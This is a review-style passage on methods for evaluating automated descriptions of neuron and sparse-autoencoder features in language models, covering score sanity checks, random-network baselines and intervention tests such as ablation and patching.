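*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al., 2025) puts 19 evaluation methods into a common mathematical form and introduces two sanity checks for the scores. Suppose a neuron responds only to dogs, and every dog in a set of pictures is labeled "dog". The Missing Labels Test deletes some of the correct labels, and the Extra Labels Test adds "dog" labels to pictures without dogs. Either change makes the labels fit the neuron less well, so a sound score should fall.

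Many popular scores fail at least one of the tests. Checking only whether a description fits the most activating inputs measures recall, which does not fall when the description also fits other inputs. By that standard, "text" is a perfect description of every neuron in a language model. The average difference in activation between inputs with and without the concept also fails, as does AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. Computing a score on a sample of top-activating and random inputs can also make it fail.

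Such failures are easy to overlook when a feature is rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on one window in 1,000, and a scorer using its description correctly marks every active window but also marks 1% of the inactive ones as active. The balanced accuracy is 0.995. Yet in 100,000 windows, the scorer would mark 100 active ones and 999 inactive ones, so about 91% of the windows it marks as active would be inactive. Anyone who wanted to use the feature as a detector would need to know that figure.

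Researchers can also test description methods on cases where they know the right answer. FIND, a benchmark from Schwettmann and colleagues (2023), consists of functions with known descriptions, and an explainer has to work out each description by experimenting with the function. Atkinson and Feucht discuss a similar test of SASC, a method that describes a feature from the short phrases that activate it most. Its developers built artificial features from known descriptions such as "contains sarcasm", and SASC recovered 88% of the descriptions. It still recovered about 67% when the developers added a lot of noise or restricted the texts it could use. Atkinson and Feucht suspect these results are inflated, because the texts came from the same dataset as the descriptions.

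CoSy (Kopf et al., 2024) generates new images from a description and measures whether they activate the neuron more than unrelated images do. This avoids relying on the images already in a dataset, but it can still leave out similar images that don't fit the description. For example, "dogs" could score well as a description of a neuron that responds to all animals, because generated pictures of dogs would activate it strongly.

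In benchmarks like FIND, every function has a correct description by design. Good results therefore show that a method can find a description when one exists, but not what it does with a feature that has no short description.

### Would the same feature get the same score again?

A score should not change much if a researcher repeats the measurement with a new sample of text. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this on about 250 SAE features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features:

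```
ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within each feature)
```

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 if every feature keeps its score. It is around 0, or slightly negative when estimated from a sample, if a feature's score in one condition reveals nothing about its score in another. The results for Apertus-8B were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
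|---|---|---|---|
| The collection of text | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| The random sample of active examples | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| The model that wrote the descriptions | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| The wording of the descriptions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Rewording a description hardly affected its simulation and detection scores, as one would hope. But using a new sample of examples from the same collection changed their ranking of features almost completely. The ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as chance would predict. Fuzzing scores were unstable no matter what changed, including the wording.

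For Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 in four very different collections of text. An average over hundreds of features may therefore be fairly reliable even when individual scores are not. Researchers who choose the ten features with the highest-scoring descriptions to examine more closely may mostly be choosing ones that scored well by chance.

Comparisons between types of SAE can also be misleading, because the differences between types are small. In Pythia's simulation scores, the random sample of examples accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. If one study reports a higher score for a new SAE than another study did for an old one, the new SAE may just have been tested on easier examples.

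The low ICCs may not be pure noise, for two reasons. First, a feature for a programming construct should score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code, because it does different things in each. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this, but they also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4, two broad collections where specialisation is a less likely cause. Second, the ICC is a ratio, so it will be low if all the features are about equally easy to describe, even when their scores change only a little.

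### Getting a high score without reading the description

Repeating a test under different settings can't reveal a flaw present in all of them. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for such flaws with simple rules based only on how a program built each test item. The rules ignore both the description and the words of the text.

The main experiment used fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features and their descriptions. Chen randomly chose 500 features of an SAE for GPT-2 small and collected 1,001 stored test runs. A typical run has 20 texts on which the feature is active and five on which it is not. In each active text, Neuronpedia's program marks the tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text. In each inactive text, it marks *n* tokens, where *n* is the average number of active tokens in the active texts,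 rounded up.

Many active tokens fall below the 30% threshold, so *n* tends to be larger than the number of marks in an active text. Inactive texts had 3.6 marks on average, and active texts had 1.9. This difference is a flaw in the program, since Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page says that both kinds of text should have the same proportion of marked tokens.

The difference makes it possible to classify texts by counting their marks. If *n* is 4, the rule labels every text with exactly four marks "inactive" and all others "active". This rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers on the same runs. Chen gave the rule the value of *n*, which the program calculates from the activations. A second rule, which used only the marks visible in a run, reached 0.905. On another 500 features it reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the scorers, but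 its advantage was unclear in a small set of runs for Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from a version of Neuronpedia's program.

Simulation on Neuronpedia's stored examples has a similar weakness. The program cuts most texts so that the strongest activation falls in the middle, and that activation was on the middle token in 91% of the active texts for the 500 features. Someone who always predicted 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest would get an average correlation of 0.73 without any description.

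Chen also examined 400 of the neurons that OpenAI had scored on top-and-random samples. Someone who knew only each text's average activation and predicted it for every token would get an average correlation of 0.288. GPT-4's predictions, which varied from token to token, averaged 0.160. A scorer can therefore raise its pooled correlation by telling active texts from inactive ones, even if it cannot tell which words matter.

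These results show that a scorer can get a high score without reading the description, but not that the language models did so. When Chen redrew the marks so that active and inactive texts followed the same pattern, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001, so the model apparently had not relied on the number of marks.

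Chen also tested whether scorers used the description. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, predicted the activations of 49 features on texts that Chen had cut at random places so that the middle token gave no clue to the activations. The correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the averages were 0.194 and 0.019. At least for these two scorers, the results answer the worry that a good simulator might succeed whatever the description.

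Chen's study does not show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. A shortcut that raises every score by the same amount does not change their order, and a preregistered test with Jev found no evidence that the shortcut had changed it. But the test was not very sensitive. When Chen added a shortcut to half of a set of 43 features, the test missed it in all 200 trials.

The level of a score is harder to defend. A balanced accuracy of 0.84 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but below the 0.97 achieved by counting marks. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random components score nearly as well as fully trained ones, 0.87 against 0.90. Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best result a rule can get on the same items without the description.

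### Searching for counterexamples

Scoring can only catch mistakes that the test texts expose, so several research groups now write or select texts that are likely to prove a description wrong. OpenAI tried an early version of this in 2023. It had GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples to its own descriptions, measured how strongly the neurons responded to them, and then had GPT-4 revise the descriptions, which raised their scores.

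In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) searched existing text for sentences that did not activate a feature but closely resembled sentences that did. These exposed overly broad descriptions that random sentences had not. The explainer then refined its descriptions step by step, following several branches so that a polysemantic feature could have more than one description.

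Other systems let a language model run the whole investigation as an agent. In *SAGE*, by Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), GPT-5 proposes four descriptions of a feature and writes a text that should activate the feature if a given description is right. After measuring the activation, the system accepts the description, rejects it, refines it or tries another text. Neuronpedia described one feature in Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the description to the ending of "can't". For a feature that Neuronpedia had linked to locks in computer programs, SAGE tested "He turned the lock on the door" and confirmed that ordinary locks did not activate it.

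Han and colleagues compared SAGE's descriptions with Neuronpedia's by measuring how often a new text written from the description activated the feature, and how well the description predicted activations on existing text. In the deepest layer they tested in GPT-OSS-20B, the success rate for new texts was 0.67 with SAGE's descriptions and 0.12 with Neuronpedia's. The gains in prediction were smaller, between 0 and 0.18 across 12 layers of three models. Prediction is probably the fairer test, because SAGE works by writing texts that activate the feature and so should do well on the first measure. The study covered only ten features per layer.

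In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an agent write 12 texts for each description that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not. One feature was first described as being about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. After testing, the agent found that the feature responded to informal French.

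They report that a revised description beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they look because each original competed against up to four revisions. With four, a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time. The ranking also relied partly on detection and fuzzing scores.

If a feature responds to particular tokens, researchers can try them all. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) can insert each token in a model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and record the feature's activation. This search would probably have shown that the supposed coffee feature in Llama 3.1 8B was mislabeled. It would help less with a feature that depends on a whole sentence.

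Counterexamples can also cast doubt on a whole class of descriptions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, studied features that seemed to represent reasoning because they were more active on texts that contained it. They added a few of the tokens associated with each feature to texts without reasoning, and this activated 45–90% of the features, depending on the set-up. Many of the features may therefore respond to words that often accompany reasoning.

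In all these systems, the network's real activations determine the result of each test. But a language model still chooses what to test and when to stop, so an agent that never tests coffins will accept "coffee" no matter how many of its tests succeed.

### When one description fits many features

Even an accurate description may not identify the feature it belongs to. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 hand-labelled SAE features from two language models. The features had only 235 different labels, and about 82% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features spread over 18 layers.

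Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5, bits of information. McCann calculates that the labels supply 6.65 bits on average, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely features.

This collection probably overstates the problem for SAEs in general. Its most common labels mostly concern singular and plural nouns, subjects and verbs, so the researchers had evidently labelled many features with related roles. A random sample of features would cover more topics. However, McCann expects language models to repeat labels more than these experts did, because the models see fewer examples and tend to write short, generic phrases.

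Detection scores cannot reveal that a label has left out a difference between features. If two features are active on the same texts and have the same description, they get the same score. The researchers' notes describe two "plural nouns" features that differ, one active in algebra and the other in several languages. Both could still get high detection scores on ordinary text.

McCann proposes a discrimination score to measure how well a description distinguishes a feature from similar ones. A researcher finds the other features with the most similar activation patterns. For each of these neighbours, the researcher collects pairs of texts, one that activates only the original feature and one that activates only the neighbour. The scorer reads the description and judges which text in each pair fits it better. For a feature that responds to plural nouns in algebra, the description "plural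 nouns" would score about 0.5 if the neighbours also respond to plural nouns, while "plural nouns in algebra" should score higher.

With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the test needs about 32 times as many scorer calls as detection. McCann has not run it, so nobody knows how many of the descriptions in use would pass. Whether a shared label is a problem depends on the claim. "The model has features for plural nouns" can be true however many such features there are, but "the model uses its plural-noun feature to choose the verb" doesn't specify which of 101 features the model uses.

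## Would the same method find meaning in a random network?

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person felt. They divided the scan into 8,064 small volumes, called voxels, and tested whether the signal in each changed while a photograph was showing. Sixteen voxels passed the test, several in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

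The test used a threshold that random noise passes about once in 1,000 tries. Over 8,064 voxels, noise alone should produce about eight false positives. Neighbouring voxels tend to pass together because researchers smooth the scans before analysing them. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a much more lenient threshold. In Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, Bennett says he wanted the minority of researchers who skipped this correction to start using it.

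Interpretability researchers can use a network with random weights in place of the salmon. They run the whole method on it, from collecting activations to scoring descriptions, and the result is the random baseline. Suppose descriptions of a trained network's features average 0.85 on a test where guessing scores 0.5. If descriptions of a random network's features average 0.80, then training accounts for only 0.05 of the trained network's 0.35 margin over guessing.

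### Saliency maps that ignore the classifier

Researchers studying image classifiers ran into this problem years before anyone used SAEs to describe features of large language models. A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's answer. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much the answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. Researchers proposed many refinements, often guided by how good the maps looked.

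In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones in stages, from the output back to the input, and redrew its saliency maps at each stage. The plain gradient maps changed, as they should if they depend on what the classifier has learned. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, barely changed even when every weight was random.

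Some methods multiply the gradient by the brightness of each pixel. This invented example with five pixels shows what can happen to them:

```
picture                     0     0     1     1     0

trained    gradient       0.3  −0.2   0.5   0.4   0.1
network    map              0     0   0.5   0.4     0

random     gradient      −0.4   0.2  −0.3   0.6   0.2
network    map              0     0  −0.3   0.6     0
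```

Both maps highlight the same two pixels because multiplying by zero blanks out the background whatever the gradient is. Maps of this kind still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar when plus and minus signs were ignored. With the signs included, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a person looking at the maps would probably have noticed only the bird.

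Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer, even though the network had never learned what a zero looks like.

An edge detector, a filter that uses no information from any classifier, produced very similar maps. The edges in a photograph of a bird look like a bird, so anyone who expects the classifier to rely on the bird will find such a map convincing. A method that passes these tests depends on the weights, but its maps may still misrepresent how the classifier uses them.

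### Readable features in random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of the model:

| Version | Embeddings of tokens | All other weights |
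|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Control | New random numbers each time a token occurs | Trained |

The re-randomised weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, in which the scorer judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

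In the largest model, scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control's scores stayed close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations also looked similar for trained and random versions in many settings, but they varied more.

The random models' features are mostly easy to recognise. In layer 20 of one random model, a feature responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described it as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". An accurate description would have been "the token 'Stark'". Another feature responded to "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or shoes.

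A random network can have a "Stark" feature because it gives the token the same embedding every time. Its layers scramble the embedding, but they scramble it in the same way each time, so the token stays recognisable. Heap and colleagues show this with a simple model. Suppose that an activation x is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary D, with amounts z that are mostly zero. A layer that multiplies x by a table of random weights W gives:

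```
x  = D z
W x = W (D z) = (W D) z
```

The amounts z stay the same, and only the dictionary changes, from D to WD. An SAE trained on the output can therefore find much the same features as one trained on the input. Real layers also contain steps such as the ReLU, but in small experiments random networks with a ReLU seemed to preserve this sparse structure, and sometimes to increase it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or increasing it matters more in random language models.

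The control fits this account. Its weights are trained, but a word looks different each time it occurs, so no feature can reliably respond to "Stark".

### How to tell simple features from abstract ones

Heap and colleagues had expected a trained model to have more abstract features than a random one, and looked for a way to measure this. For each feature, they calculated what share of its total activation fell on each distinct token in its strongest examples, and took the entropy of these shares:

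```
entropy = − Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ        pₜ: share of the activation on token t
```

A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers combine words into more general ideas. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

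Features with both high entropy and a good description are better evidence of abstraction than features with high entropy alone, because a feature that responds to arbitrary tokens also has high entropy, as the control's features did. In the random models, descriptions tended to get worse as entropy rose, but the trained model had some features with both high entropy and high scores. One in layer 20, which the explainer described as responding to parts of surnames, scored 0.90. The feature's published examples all mention actresses such as Angelina Jolie and Lena Dunham, so even this description may be too broad.

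This helps explain how the average scores can be so similar. Features that respond to single tokens are the easiest to describe, and random models have plenty of them. A trained model may replace some of them with more interesting features that are harder to describe, which would lower its average.

In a forum thread about the result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE …*, several people made a similar point. One blamed the evaluation method and expected good SAE features from random networks to be much worse than those from real ones. Another noted that Bricken and colleagues had already tried a random version of their one-layer model in 2023. They found many features for single tokens but could not make much sense of the others, and concluded that training had added structure beyond that of the text.

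The structure already in the input may matter more for language than for other data. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. A rare word often has a meaning by itself, while a single chess move seldom reveals a fork or a pin, so a random chess network has less meaning in its input to pass on.

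The description "responds to 'Stark'" is faithful to the activations of the random network's feature, but it doesn't describe anything the network learned from training. A trained network could have a "Stark" feature that it uses to write about *Game of Thrones*, and the description of that feature would score no better than the random network's. This kind of baseline therefore can't separate a trained network's real features from its spurious ones.

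### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model trained and made parts of the SAE random instead. In an SAE, the encoder determines when each feature is active and the decoder stores the direction that the feature adds to the activation. They tested three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can move only a limited distance during training.
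- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates each feature are random. Only the thresholds and the decoder are trained.

They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them on several tests. For descriptions, they asked GPT-4o mini to tell 50 texts that activated a feature from 50 that did not. For probing, they picked the one feature that best separated two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how accurately it classified other texts. For editing, they copied feature values from one city to another and checked whether the model placed Paris in Japan while still saying people there speak French.

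According to their summary, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for descriptions against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these figures do not all come from the same restricted version:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
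| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No restricted version came close to the fully trained SAE on every measure. Across two models, three layers and two types of SAE, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. So training the whole SAE usually helps, but often by much less than comparing its scores only with guessing would suggest.

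Probing, like the salmon scan, searches so many candidates that some can match by chance. A researcher who picks the best of 73,728 features will probably find one that happens to track positive reviews, even if the features are random. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the size of the dictionary alone can inflate probing scores.

The editing score is also hard to interpret, because an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. In one layer of Llama 3 8B, a frozen SAE that had failed completely, with no variance explained and a probing score of 0.50, still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

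### How random are the random parts?

The soft-frozen decoder can learn more than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. The restriction still allows a direction such as this one:

```
final direction = 0.8 × random start + 0.6 × any direction at right angles to it
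```

A direction can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any real feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This partial match may be enough to do well on these tests, even though Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the restricted directions have practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly while staying within the limit. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of about 0.31. Variance explained fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

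In both versions with a restricted decoder, the encoder could learn freely. The encoder determines which texts activate a feature, and the descriptions are about those texts, so high description scores in those versions may reflect real learning. The version with a frozen encoder is a stricter test of descriptions, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

Random directions can also be useful without meaning anything individually. With 73,728 of them, an encoder can find a combination that roughly rebuilds most activations. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that this is mainly what happens when the directions are frozen, though they have not confirmed it. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". However, a good combination is not enough for a researcher who labels one feature and changes it by itself,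 because the label is a claim about that one direction.

### When the true features are known

Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data that allows a more direct test. Each activation had 100 dimensions and was the sum of about 20 directions drawn from a dictionary of 3,200. The SAEs had exactly 3,200 features, and the right number of them were active on average. A true direction counted as well matched if some column of the SAE's decoder pointed almost the same way.

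When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for instance, matched 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. TopK allows a fixed number of active features for each input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Since TopK succeeded, the data must have contained enough information to find the directions, so a lack of information doesn't explain why the other three failed.

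In a more realistic version, the most common directions appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. TopK SAEs found 43% of the directions, while the other types found only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all the times that any direction is active, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the directions.

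Switching to TopK may not solve the problem. On Gemma's real activations, restricted versions of TopK came about as close to the fully trained version as restricted versions of the other types did to theirs. Heap and colleagues also used TopK in their main experiments and still found similar scores for trained and random models. TopK may have done well on the artificial data because that data had independent features and a known number of active ones, which suited it.

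### A significance test against random networks

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turn the comparison with random networks into a statistical test:

1. Choose a number T that measures how well an explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe on texts it was not trained on.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record T.
3. Create B random networks with the same architecture.
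4. Apply the whole method to each random network, fitting a new explanation every time, and record T again.
5. Count how many random networks did at least as well as the trained one, and calculate the p-value:

```
p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)
```

A small p-value means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 random networks, the trained network has to beat them all to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. In that case p is 1/21, or about 0.048, but if one random network matches it, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

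Méloux and colleagues first tried this on BERT, using probes that predicted whether a film review was positive from the model's average activations. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on 20 randomised copies of BERT. A random BERT still gives each word its own list of numbers, so a probe can learn that the list for "terrible" tends to appear in negative reviews. The probe learns about sentiment from the labels, so the network only has to keep the words distinguishable.

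BERT may still represent sentiment despite this result. The later layers had a larger lead over the random copies, and a test with more reviews or more random networks might have detected a difference. In another test, probes identified nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, and the middle layers did beat the random networks.

A researcher who tests many layers is likely to find one that passes by luck, which was the original problem in the salmon study. The version of BERT in the paper has 12 layers. A simple correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by 12, to about 0.0042, and a p-value that small requires at least 239 random networks.

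### What to randomise

The right baseline depends on the claim. To test whether a language model had learned where places are, Méloux and colleagues randomised Pythia's layers but kept its trained embeddings, which contain some geographical information. The trained model's final layers beat this baseline, so they added something to what the embeddings held. If the researchers had randomised the embeddings too, the trained model could have beaten the baseline because of its embeddings alone.

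Comparison with random weights is also an easy test to pass. Méloux and colleagues call ruling out such artefacts "a very low bar" and want researchers to compare explanations with meaningful alternatives as well. To test a claim that a network recognises tumours, for example, researchers could train a second network on the same scans with shuffled diagnoses, as Adebayo and colleagues did with the labels on their pictures. The second network would still learn something, but it could not learn what tumours look like.

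If a method does better on a trained network than on a random one, its result depends on training, but several incompatible explanations could pass this test. The Othello probes that looked for black and white discs could read the board from the trained network, so they would probably have done much better on it than on a random one. That comparison would not have led researchers to look for "mine" and "theirs" instead.

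## Does changing a feature have the effect its description predicts?

A feature can predict a network's output without affecting it. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a minimal example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Two features always have the same activation, but the network uses only one of them to produce its output. The unused feature predicts the output just as well, and a description of when it is active would score just as high, but changing that feature does not change the output.

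A feature can also have an effect that is hard to guess from the texts that activate it. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition. When they strengthened it, the model wrote about war. Together, these findings suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". An explainer who saw only the activating texts might have called it "business competition", which fits those texts but does not predict that the model would write about war.

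Only an intervention can test a claim about effects. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's refusals of harmful requests to show what each kind of evidence supports. If activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse, refusal can be read from that layer. If editing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the edit has that effect on the prompts tested. The edit could still fail on a new kind of prompt, and it does not show that this layer normally determines whether the model refuses.

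### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers mostly use three interventions. Let z be a feature's activation on some input and d its direction:

```
ablation   1. run the network on an input up to the feature's layer
           2. set z to 0, or to its average over many inputs
           3. run the remaining layers and compare the output

patching   1. run the network on a source input and record z
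           2. run it on a second input, but replace z with the recorded value
           3. check whether the output now fits the source input

steering   1. run the network on an input up to the feature's layer
           2. add a chosen amount to z, often at every token
           3. let the network write, and read the text
```

Each edit adds the change in z, multiplied by d, to the layer's activation. If z is 4, ablation subtracts 4d, and patching in a value of 9 adds 5d. Steering might add 40d, which could push the activation far beyond anything ordinary text produces.

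Patching also works on larger parts of a network. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher stores the activation of one part of the model on this prompt, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place of the new one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

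### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these it does.

The researchers first trained a replacement model, a more readable network that imitates Claude and has 30 million features in place of Claude's neurons. For this prompt, they traced which features activated which others. They labelled the features by reading texts that activated them, and grouped those with related meanings. In the diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote the answer "Austin".

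The diagram describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Claude itself. They suppressed a group of features by setting the features' activations to a negative multiple of their original values, which is a stronger edit than setting them to zero.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" features weaken, "say a capital" features hardly change, and Claude names other state capitals |
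| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" features weaken and "Texas" features hardly change |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Claude's answer is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Claude answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same question about Oakland. The last result is the most convincing because the labels predicted one particular wrong answer. An edit that only damaged the computation would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

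The experiment shows that Claude's answer depends on an intermediate state that the "Texas" label describes well. This may not be the only route to the answer, since Lindsey and colleagues also report a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Another limitation, raised by Šekrst and Geld (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, is that the edited features belong to the replacement model. If that model misrepresented Claude, many of its predictions about Claude's answers should fail, so the experiment reduces this worry but does not remove it.

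Some results in the table are also weaker evidence than they look. The method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer match the diagram automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's answers. They also say that the cases they present are successes, and that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

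A label can also predict where in the text an edit should work. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break before the second line, which suggested that Claude was planning the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and strengthened one for "green". They tried this edit at different tokens, and it changed the prediction for the last word only at the line break.

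### Descriptions that failed both tests

The neuron descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 XL did much worse. Many were wrong even about what activates the neurons. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence and active in another about Philadelphia. Huang and colleagues, who tested only high-scoring descriptions, found a correlation of −0.1 between GPT-4's scores and accuracy on their own test. Within that group, a higher score was therefore no reason to trust a description more, though this is little evidence about low-scoring descriptions.

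For the interventions, the researchers chose concepts that the descriptions often mention, such as numbers, verbs and locations, and tasks that depend on those concepts. One task was to name a country's capital. If neurons described as responding to locations encode which country a prompt is about, copying their activations from a prompt about France into one about Canada should change the answer from "Ottawa" to "Paris".

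Huang and colleagues ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions scored, swapped the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, and counted how often the answer changed as expected. On most tasks, this worked about as well as swapping randomly chosen neurons, and only the descriptions about numbers did better. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words in the test prompts worked far better than either method. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

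That comparison somewhat favours the correlation method, which could use the test prompts, unlike GPT-4. But it shows that the layer contained neurons with the expected effect and that the descriptions did not identify them. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as expected, so part of the problem may be that one neuron is too small a unit for a claim about effects.

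### Do the scores used to find features predict their effects?

Correlation worked well for Huang and colleagues when they swapped hundreds of neurons at once, but it is a poor guide to the effect of changing a single SAE feature. Guo and colleagues tested this on four language models and eleven tasks, including arithmetic and recalling facts. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Ablating the feature that a standard ranking placed first for this task hardly changed that probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration, so the results across all the tasks matter more.

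They compared two ways of predicting what an ablation would do. The first fitted a straight line relating a feature's activation to the model's output across many prompts, and used the line to predict the change. The second used the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the activation changed slightly. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the line in only 17–35%.

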